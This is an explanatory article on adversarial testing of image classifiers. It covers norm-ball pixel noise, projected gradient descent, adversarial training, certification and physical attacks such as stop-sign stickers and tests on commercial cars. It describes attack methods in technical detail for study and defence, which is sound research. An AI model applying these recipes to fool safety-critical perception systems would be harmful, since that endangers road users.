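# Choosing what adversarial tests search: pixel noise, physical variation and realistic scenarios

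## What an adversarial test searches over

An adversarial test is a deliberate search for inputs on which an AI system fails. An ordinary test measures the system's error rate on a fixed collection of examples, whereas an adversarial tester may alter a picture, move an object, build a street in a simulator or search an archive of photographs to find errors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) traces the field's early focus on tiny pixel changes to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who altered correctly classified photographs so slightly that they looked the same to a person, but the classifier gave the altered versions different labels.

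Adversarial tests can search over more than pixel changes. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) point out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a model that resists small changes to all of an image's pixels may still fail when someone rotates the image a little. A score from an adversarial test therefore means little without a description of its search space, which is the set of inputs, or of settings that generate inputs, that the tester may try.

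A car's camera system may, for example, have to recognise a school bus. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used computer-drawn buses to test Inception-v3, a Google image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Each picture it takes is 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in all. The pose of a rigid bus takes only six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Testers who search over pixels usually allow only faint noise. A quarter turn of the bus changes a great many pixels by large amounts, so their search will never find the turned bus, however long it runs.

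### The general problem

Write f for the model, x for the original input and y for its correct label. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. The tester's problem is then:

choose a setting s from S to maximise L(f(g(x, s)), y), provided that y is still the correct label for g(x, s).

The generator g turns the original input and a setting into a test input. S is the search space. The condition at the end is the validity rule, which excludes test inputs whose correct answer has changed. The search method, which is not in the formula, determines which of the failures in S the tester finds.

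In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) define the generator in nearly this form. Their g takes an image and a list of settings, each from its own range. They measure the size of a change in the settings, such as degrees of rotation, instead of in pixels. Pixel noise is a special case with one setting for every pixel value. The formula also covers the other kinds of test if it is interpreted a little more loosely.

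| Test | The setting s | What g does | Why "school bus" should still be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 268,203 small numbers | Adds them to the photograph | The changes are too faint to alter what a person sees |
| Sticker | A printed pattern and its place on the bus | Puts the sticker on a real bus and photographs it | A bus with a sticker is a bus |
| Turned bus | Six pose numbers | Draws a 3D model in that pose | The object is the same, if enough of it shows |
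| Simulated street | Positions, speeds, weather, time of day | Runs the simulator and records the camera's view | The simulator put a bus there |
| Stored photographs | A place in an archive | Fetches that photograph | People labelled it "school bus" |

Several of the field's terms fit into this table. Testers usually keep pixel noise inside a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by a rule called a norm. The sticker is a physically realisable attack, which means it must still work when printed and photographed from different distances and angles. Turning the bus or adding fog is a semantic change, one that a person would name, however many pixels it alters. In the simulated street, a safety requirement such as "the car stops before it reaches the bus" often replaces the label, and engineers call the automated search for a violation falsification.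 The archive search has no original x to alter. The failures it finds are natural adversarial examples, real inputs selected because models get them wrong.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. They ran five test generators on three classification tasks and had software and 220 people check the results. The software passed 84% of the generated inputs as valid and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. But a valid input can still have the wrong label attached. If a generator bends a handwritten 3 until everyone reads it as an 8, the image is still a valid digit, but the change was not label-preserving. A test that still expects "3" will wrongly count the correct answer, "8", as a failure.

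Testers establish the correct label for an image in different ways. A small norm ball lets them assume the label because, as Gilmer and colleagues put it, the label spreads from a known point to its near neighbours. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no norm limit, so they had to rely on human judges and would count a picture only if every judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird or plainly showed a bicycle. This strict rule discards hard cases that a deployed system may have to handle. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separately counts the generated images that keep their label in the evaluators' judgement and those that leave the evaluators unsure.

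A tester who can only submit inputs and read the scores has to estimate slopes by nudging one number at a time, so a small space takes far fewer queries to search. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calculate that a single estimate takes 120,001 queries for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels. Alcorn and colleagues used the same approach to estimate slopes for the pose of an object. They wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine, which gave them nine numbers, and nudging each one up and down takes 18 renders. The choice of search method also matters within a single space. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about the inside of a vehicle, reports that optimised search was substantially more effective than random search at finding failures.

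### Possible, plausible and probable

A valid test case can still be strange, and people who argue about whether a test is "realistic" often have different standards in mind. A case is possible if nothing rules it out, plausible if the deployed system could encounter it, and probable, in the sense used here, if someone has estimated how often it occurs. This last standard requires only an estimate, so it includes a case with an estimated frequency of one in a million and excludes an ordinary-looking case that has no estimate.

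An overturned bus is clearly possible, because Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs online of overturned buses that the classifier mislabelled. It is plausible for a camera in a car, but hardly for one that counts buses through a depot gate. To establish whether it is probable, someone would have to count the crashes that leave a bus on its side or roof, then work out the angles from which a passing car would see it. Alcorn and colleagues did not attempt this, and their purpose did not require it. The classifier mislabelled about 97% of the poses they sampled for a typical object, but they sampled the angles uniformly, whereas buses on roads are mostly upright.

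Fog is easier because it is possible and plausible almost anywhere that cars drive, and weather records give its frequency for a particular route and season. But the validity rule is still hard to apply. In thick enough fog nobody can tell that there is a bus, so the tester has to decide how dense the fog can be before it is unfair to demand the answer "school bus".

An image of a bus with optimised noise is possible only in the sense that it is a valid input. Its plausibility depends on whether someone can alter the image between the camera and the model. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt this, because ordinary information security should keep such a person out, and anyone with that much access could change the prediction directly. Riccio and Tonella add that this kind of corruption rarely occurs in the field unless the camera malfunctions, and they consider pixel manipulation more relevant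 to security testing than to functional testing. Estimating how often such images occur is even harder. The tester computes the noise from the model under test, so a different model would require different noise, and there is no fixed set of such images to count.

Human ratings can support a claim that a test scene is plausible. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark that uses an image generator to add obstacles to road scenes, five raters scored the pictures from 1 to 5. The average was 4.31 for visual realism and 4.47 for whether the scene made physical sense. These high scores don't measure how often such obstacles appear on real roads.

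### Attackers and accidents

Whether a test should measure how often failures occur depends on its purpose. If the purpose is security, a failure can matter even when the input that causes it is rare in nature, because an attacker who finds that input can use it every day. Reliability depends on how often failures arise without an attacker, so the frequency of conditions such as fog matters.

The EU AI Act treats errors and attacks separately. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties and lists adversarial examples among the threats. The EU amended the Act in 2026. It applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

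A security test needs a threat model, which states who or what can change the input, in which ways, with what knowledge and for what purpose. The search space covers only the ways the input can change. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which the attack occurs. The attacker's knowledge directly affects the search method. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attacker) can compute gradients exactly, while a black-box attacker may only be able to query the model. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst adversary.

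Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have over the input. The most constrained attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Someone pirating a boxing match has more freedom, because viewers will tolerate cropping and borders as long as they can follow the fight. A banned visitor who must get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard can wear any disguise that looks like a real face. Spammers can write whatever they like as long as readers still get the advertisement, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. In 2018 they could not find a real product for which undetectable changes were a compelling description of the threat, although most of the defences they surveyed assumed something close to this.

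Their best-known example concerns a stop sign. Researchers had designed stickers that made classifiers misread one. A vandal could get a better result by knocking the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over. The fallen sign is thus the same test case under two threat models, but the tester needs to know how easily a person could cause it under one and how often it happens by itself under the other.

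### Worst case and average case

Security work tends to measure the worst case, and reliability work the average. For a single photograph of a bus, the worst-case measure records a failure if any valid setting in S fools the model. The average-case measure also requires a probability distribution P over the settings, and gives the chance that a setting drawn from P fools the model. Suppose that S holds 1,000 poses, all equally likely under P, and that the model fails on one of them. The worst-case result is then a failure, while the average failure rate is 0.1%. Both results are correct, and a buyer of the camera system could reasonably want to know both.

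Published scores often mix averages and worst cases. Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial robustness is usually reported as an average over photographs of the worst case found around each one. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses averages throughout. For each combination of changes, such as low blur, high brightness and medium zoom, it computes the share of test inputs that the model still gets right, then takes the plain mean over the combinations. Three kinds of change at six levels each give 216 combinations. The plain mean counts them equally, so it equals the expected share of correct answers on the road only if all 216 occur equally often there. Estimates of real risk have to weight each combination by its frequency.

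A middle course is to require the model to be right on all but a small fraction of the settings. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares this with worst-case robustness, which lowers ordinary accuracy and can require an arbitrarily large number of training examples. For some classes of problem, tolerating even a tiny fraction of failures brings the number of examples needed back to that of ordinary learning, with almost no loss of accuracy.

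An average can also account for attackers, if someone guesses how often they are present. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a comparison in which a model hardened against pixel noise was better than an undefended one only if attackers using that kind of noise were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### When the search finds nothing

A successful search shows that a failure exists, provided the input is valid. An unsuccessful search shows much less, because it covers only the handful of inputs that the attack produced. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) formally distinguishes "this attack failed" from "no adversarial example exists in this ball", which is a claim about every input in the ball. Scores from a weak search therefore overstate robustness. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that were shown to be less robust than first reported in three papers by Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner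 and (for one of them) Anish Athalye. One warning sign is a model that scores better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so its search must have got stuck.

What a tester can conclude from a search that finds no failures depends on how the search covered the space. If S is finite and the tester tries everything in it, the result is conclusive. For example, a model that gets every stored photograph of a bus right has no failures in that archive. If the tester makes 3,000 independent random draws from a stated distribution and finds no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 0.1%. They can't say this after an optimiser tries 3,000 settings, choosing each one based on the last, because those settings are not a random sample.

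Testing a continuous setting, such as rotation angle, at selected values leaves the values in between unchecked. Mohapatra and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries a million evenly spaced rotations between 0 and 90 degrees. If the attack fails at 30 degrees and again at 30.00009, some angle in between may still fool the model. Only a proof can rule that out, and they built a tool that produces such proofs for rotation, colour, brightness and contrast on small image classifiers. The guarantee still covers only the search space, a limit that Mucsányi and colleagues stress for worst-case methods in general. For example, a proof that no rotation up to ten degrees fools the classifier doesn't cover a bus rotated by eleven degrees or a bus in fog.

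## Pixel noise bounded by a norm

Most published adversarial tests search a norm ball around an original image. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues listed well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn image, may add noise up to a fixed size, and succeeds if the model makes an error. These rules don't specify how to measure the size of the noise, and that choice determines which images the tester may try.

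### Four ways to measure a change

Suppose the colour values of a photograph run from 0 to 1, so that adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file differ by 1/255. The noise is a list of changes, one for each value. A norm reduces this list to a single number, and the tester sets a budget, the largest number allowed.

| Norm | What it measures | Budget on CIFAR-10 | Budget on ImageNet | What it permits |
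|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many pixels changed | 5 to 20 | 20 to 100 | Any change at all to a few pixels |
| L1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | 12 | 40 | A few large changes or many tiny ones |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 | 3.0 | The same choice, but large changes cost more |
| L-infinity | The largest single change | 8/255 | 4/255 | A faint change to every value at once |

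CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a set of larger photographs used to train the 1,000-category classifiers. The L0 budgets come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), and the other budgets are the reference values in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

These balls have very different shapes. An L2 budget of 3.0 lets a tester turn nine values from black to full brightness, because the square root of nine is three, or move all 268,203 values of the school bus photograph by about one and a half levels each. The L-infinity budget of 4/255 rules out the nine large changes but allows every value to move by four levels. That change has an L2 length of about 8.1, well outside the L2 ball.

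### Why random noise misses what a search finds

A simple model shows why such faint changes can matter. It multiplies each of the 268,203 values by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "school bus" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.001 or -0.001, and the noise can change each value by at most 8/255.

A tester who knows the weights lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

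268,203 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 8.4

If the tester flips a coin for each sign instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical size of a sum of random signs grows only with the square root of their number:

√268,203 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.016

The ratio between the two results is about 518, the square root of the number of inputs. If the original score was 2, the informed tester can reverse the answer by changing each value by less than two levels. Random noise at the full eight levels would have to shift the score by 123 times the typical amount, which never happens in practice. A model can therefore withstand any amount of random noise in testing and still have a failure very close to every image.

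For the same model, the worst-case perturbation within the table's ImageNet budgets changes the score by 4.2 under L-infinity, 1.6 under L2, at most 0.3 under L0 and 0.04 under L1. The model's score depends evenly on pixels across the whole picture, so changing only a few of them has little effect. A model that relied heavily on a handful of pixels could be far more vulnerable to L0 attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

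Real networks aren't linear. The best direction of change shifts as the image changes, so the standard attack recalculates it after each small step. This attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity ball it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each value should move to make the model more wrong.
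3. Move every value by one small fixed step in its direction, however steep or shallow the slope.
4. Project back into the ball: trim any change that exceeds the budget, and any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.

In symbols, with δ for the noise, α for the step size and the notation of the general problem above, each round computes:

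new δ = project(δ + α × sign(gradient of L(f(x + δ), y)))

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) train models using ten steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255. That is enough for any pixel value to cross the ball's full width of 16/255. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single large step, treating the network as if it were the linear model above.

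PGD needs a usable gradient, which some models don't provide. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read ballots, describes models so confident in their answers that the gradient was computed as exactly zero. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, so it misses the model's failures and the model looks robust. Researchers call this gradient masking. The study got around it with a modified loss.

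Partly for this reason, testers now usually run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses; an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

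### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, which runs the attack during training and teaches the model the correct label for each attacked image. It looks for model weights θ that solve:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of the maximum over δ in the ball of L(f(x + δ), y)

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. In the linear example, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the attack lowers the score of a bus by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against the attack therefore penalises that sum, which favours dropping weak clues that an attacker could exploit together. Some of those clues may have been useful, which is one possible reason hardened models tend to lose accuracy on unperturbed images.

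Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal training step. Their best CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images and classified 74% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. They estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

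A larger model without this training is no safer. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three sizes of a general-purpose vision model with noise of 3/255. Image retrieval scores fell below 1.6% for all three, including the largest, which has 300 million parameters.

### Certification

Certification tries to prove that no change within some distance alters the model's answer, which a failed attack cannot show. For the linear model, if the score is 2 and the worst change of up to 1.8 levels per value moves it by about 1.9, no change within that limit can reverse the answer. For a deep network, the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case, so certifiers compute a conservative bound instead.

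Interval bound propagation starts with the range each pixel value could take and computes the range of every quantity in the network, layer by layer. If the final ranges show that no other class can score highest, no allowed noise can change the prediction. The ranges become wider than necessary because the calculation lets every quantity reach its extreme at the same time, even where the network makes that impossible. Another approach bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of input change.

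Randomised smoothing works on almost any model, because it replaces the model's answer with a vote. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the most common answer. Let p be a cautious low estimate of the winner's share of the vote and q a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. The certified L2 radius is:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

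Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Certifying the ImageNet budget of 3.0 with the same noise would require the winning class to lose no more than about one vote in a billion.

A certificate in one norm can also guarantee very little in another. The L-infinity radius that an L2 certificate guarantees is its L2 radius divided by the square root of the number of inputs (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*). For the bus photograph, an L2 radius of 0.64 becomes about a third of one brightness level, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

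Their main complaint is that a certificate can be given to a wrong answer, because it only measures the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. If an attacker has turned a bus into an "ostrich" before the image reaches the system, the system can certify "ostrich". A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would get a certificate for every image. Anyone who can read the certificates also learns where not to look for failures, which speeds up an attack. And certificates for norm balls are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image.

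The point about wrong answers matters more in deployment than in a benchmark, where testers know the true labels and can count only images that are both certified and correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other safeguards, so that certification becomes "security theater". They support this prediction about user behavior mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which vendors can turn into advertising, rather than with cases of users who relied on a certificate and came to harm.

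### Do small changes keep the label?

The argument for testing in norm balls is that small changes keep the correct label, that results are comparable across papers because the ball is an exactly defined set, and that a model that isn't robust inside the ball can't be robust anywhere.

The claim about labels makes the tests easy to run, because a computer can mark millions of test images without asking anyone. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the standard metric meant it as a toy problem in which evaluation would be easy.

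Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, show that a norm bound can allow changes to what a picture depicts. They altered an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. Noise with an L2 length of 24.3 was nearly imperceptible, while an edit with a length of 23.2 removed the ball and left a strawberry. Any L2 ball centred on the original photograph and large enough to include the noisy version also includes the edited one. A model that labels the original correctly and gives the same answer throughout that L2 ball must get the edited picture wrong. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term "excessive invariance" for a model keeping its answer when it should change it.

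Both lengths are far above the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, and the paper acknowledges that the photograph is ambiguous because it contains two objects. The example is therefore evidence against using L2 length to measure what people see, but much weaker evidence against using the small balls that testers use.

Their experiment on handwritten digits is more directly relevant to those. They took an image of a digit, found the training image of a different digit that matched it most closely after small shifts and rotations, and altered the first image to look more like the second, within a fixed limit. Forty people then identified the digits in the altered images. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, which digit defences commonly used, the most common answer changed for 21% of the images. In the L0 version, which altered about 26 pixels on average, the most common answer changed for 55%.

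Jacobsen and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their conclusion that hardening makes this kind of error worse. On the altered L0 digits, an undefended model agreed with people 54% of the time, while a model hardened against L0 changes agreed only 38% of the time. Two models with other defences scored 56% and 58%, slightly better than the undefended one. On the L-infinity digits, nearly every model failed every time, including the undefended one, so those results aren't evidence that hardening caused the failures.

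Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem in CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model and estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original label. The study was small, but their separate extrapolation from training runs also levels off near 90%, so the ceiling for scores on this test is probably about 90%, not 100%.

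### An exact set with an inexact score

Norm balls have made results comparable to a degree that few other adversarial tests can match. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of hardened models, runs AutoAttack on all of them with the same budgets. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, set its results beside the accuracy of ordinary models. These were the best figures as of July 2026:

| Test | Best hardened model, under attack | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
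|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates the loss from hardening, because the best ordinary models often have different designs and more training data. Bunzel compared hardened ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same design and found an average gap of 8.5 points. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

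The norm ball is defined exactly, but the score is an upper bound on the model's true accuracy within it, because attacks can miss failures. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with L0 budgets, its new attack broke 455 images that an established ensemble missed, while the ensemble broke 263 that the new attack missed, so running either one alone would have given too high a score.

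The ranking of defences also depends on the budget. Scionis and colleagues measured how accuracy falls as the budget grows and found that the curves of different models often cross. When they moved away from the standard L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet under L-infinity, all ten moved at least two places. The standard leaderboard has no L0 or L1 ranking, so a model that ranks first on it may still be weak against changes to a few pixels.

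Noise can look different even under the same norm and budget. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) took three L1 attacks that tend to make large changes to a few values and limited how much any one value could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, the limited attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80%. The same L1 budget therefore allows both conspicuous specks and a faint haze, and a success rate alone doesn't show which of them an attack produced.

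### Is robustness in the ball necessary?

Robustness in the ball is not necessary for robustness in every realistic search space. It would be if all those spaces contained the ball, because adding settings to a search can't improve the worst case, but many of them don't. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in every norm. A small rotation is outside the ball for the same reason, and the set of all rotated images doesn't contain the ball because no rotation produces optimised noise. A model can therefore pass a test on rotations and fail one in the ball, or the reverse.

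Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known defence for handwritten-digit recognition that nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least a short distance from the strokes. Any person could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. In a cruder test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

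Conversely, ordinary classifiers collapse under attacks in the ball but make fewer errors on unaltered photographs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. By Bunzel's figures, the best hardened ImageNet model misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered photographs and the best ordinary model 9.0%, so hardening makes this attack easier.

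Robustness to norm-bounded pixel noise is necessary against attackers who can set pixel values freely. They can use any perturbation within the bound, so a model that fails on one is vulnerable to these attackers.

### What the ball can still measure

Defenders of the norm ball have given three reasons to keep it, and they support different uses.

Ian Goodfellow, who helped introduce the toy problem and is one of Gilmer's co-authors, defends small-noise work as basic research into how networks work. Researchers originally hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions come from training directly on the metric and don't seem to generalise to other threat models.

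Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested a related hope, that hardened models come to categorize images as people do, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two hardened ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every human choice matched exactly one of the two disagreeing models. A fairer comparison uses 17 other hardened models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

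The ball also gives a lower bound on vulnerability. The best ImageNet model fails on 37.9% of images under AutoAttack. It gets 21.2% wrong without any noise, and noise of at most four levels adds 16.7 points. Excluding images whose correct label the noise changed, an attacker with at least this much freedom can cause at least this many errors. A good score doesn't give an upper bound, because the attacker may have many options outside the ball.

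Finally, some attackers do control the digital input. Someone who uploads a file to a website chooses every pixel value and doesn't need noise that survives printing and a camera. Gilmer and colleagues' examples include people who post banned images or harass someone with private pictures. Like the boxing pirate, these people don't need to stay inside the ball as long as the content remains recognisable, though subtle changes may help them deny what they did or go unnoticed for longer.

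Other common examples fit even less well. A driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera can spray the number plate so that it overexposes in the photograph, and then a human reviewer can't read it either. Someone who makes a bank's software misread the amount on a cheque will probably see the payment reversed once a clerk looks at the image.

Goodfellow disagrees with part of this criticism. His co-authors treat a model with more errors overall as easier to attack, but he argues that the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method computes only one altered image for each original, out of the vast number in the ball, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. Anyone who can obtain a model's gradients can therefore produce such errors on demand, which gives the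 operator of an upload filter a reason to test the ball as well as crops and borders.

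## Attacks built from real objects

In a physically realisable attack, someone alters a real object, such as a school bus, so that a camera system misidentifies it. The attacker can rarely edit the image file and doesn't control the position from which the camera photographs the bus.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on stop signs and described the constraints that physical attackers face but pixel editors don't. The change must lie on the object's surface, so the attacker can't alter background pixels. Published tests commonly use stickers that cover about 5% of the image, according to *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024). In the school bus photograph, that would leave the attacker about 13,400 of the 268,203 values. The change must also be visible to the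 camera, which rules out the faint noise that fills the usual norm balls. The attacker has to print the pattern, and a printer can't produce some colours and reproduces others inexactly. The same pattern must work at different distances and angles and in different light, so it can't depend on particular pixels.

The remaining changes can extend far outside the norm ball, because ink can change a value by much more than the ball allows. Moving each of those 13,400 values by half its range gives an L2 length of about 58, while the usual ImageNet limit is 3.0.

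### One pattern for many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard way to search this space, which they call expectation over transformation. The attacker solves:

choose a surface p to maximise the average, over views t drawn from T, of log P(target | t(p)) − λ × d(t(p), t(x))

x is the object's original surface and p is the altered one. Each view t turns a surface into a picture taken from a particular angle and distance under particular lighting, and T is the probability distribution over views. The target is the wrong label the attacker wants. The last term measures how different the pictures of x and p look, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against p. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so the search estimates it from a fresh batch of random views at every step.

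In the general problem, the tester chose every setting, but here the attacker chooses the pattern p once, and t is then drawn at random for each photograph. An attacker who could refit p to every photograph would do at least as well on average, and usually better, which is one reason digital attacks look stronger than physical ones.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, also favours patterns that work tolerably from every viewpoint. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from three viewpoints and 1% from a fourth, while another gives it 70% from all four. The first has the higher average probability (74.5% against 70%), but the search would choose the second because its average logarithm is higher (−0.36 against −1.16).

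The attack's success depends on T, the range of views it is designed for. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a more visible change, and that no pattern works if the range is wide enough. A pattern is also not guaranteed to work for views outside T. Athalye and colleagues built T from computer renderings with random lighting, camera noise and colour errors. Eykholt and colleagues added photographs of real signs, because simulated changes can miss physical effects.

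### Whether the attack survives a moving camera

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. Inception-v3, the classifier from the school bus example, labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and classified it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 and classified it correctly in ten. It misclassified none of the photographs of unaltered prints of the two objects. The search had covered every rotation but only a narrow range of distances, with the farthest 1.2 times the nearest.

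A car approaching a sign covers a much wider range of distances. Eykholt and colleagues tested their stop sign from 5 to 40 feet, and their best stickers made a classifier classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 positions. When they filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled video frames. But the team trained this classifier itself, on 17 kinds of sign, and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With a partly random crop, the success rate averaged 70%. A real car needs a detector that first finds the sign in the whole scene.

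*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) reports the opposite result for a detector. The researchers altered pictures of stop signs with three existing methods, printed them and photographed them from several distances. Most of the alterations stopped working, and more of them failed as the distance grew. Athalye and colleagues took such failures as a reason to optimise over views. Eykholt's team then shared its sticker data with the sceptics, who replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues reported soon afterwards that an improved version did fool a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes consistent success against one commercial system in real driving.

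In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. The attacks are designed to hide a sign from a detector. The team reproduced each attack on two publicly available detectors, printed the results and drove the cars past them. With five pairings of car and sign type, this gave 30 combinations. Twenty-eight never worked, and the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, worked every time.

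The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacker had not seen. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

Part of the drop comes from a change in what counts as success. The earlier papers mostly averaged over video frames, whereas Wang and colleagues measured whether the car displayed the sign when the driver needed it. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed whenever the car could detect the sign. If the attack has a 50% chance in each of five stretches of road, its chance of succeeding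 in all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A fake sign has to succeed only once, so its chance at the same rate is 97%.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to attacks on academic detectors that the attacker knew fully. The detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign in all frames from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% when the calculation included memory. The calculation probably underestimates the attack's success, because it treats the stretches of road as independent even though the sign and the light stay the same throughout the approach. Memory also can't fully explain the commercial results, because the one car without it resisted every attack too.

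There are other reasons not to read 6.67% as the risk on the road. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car has about 22 seconds to detect a sign over 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so detection may have been easier in the test than on the road. They ran each combination three times, and three failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, although 84 failures across 28 combinations are harder to dismiss. They also did not test fake signs on the commercial cars, although fake signs are, by their own reasoning, the easier attack.

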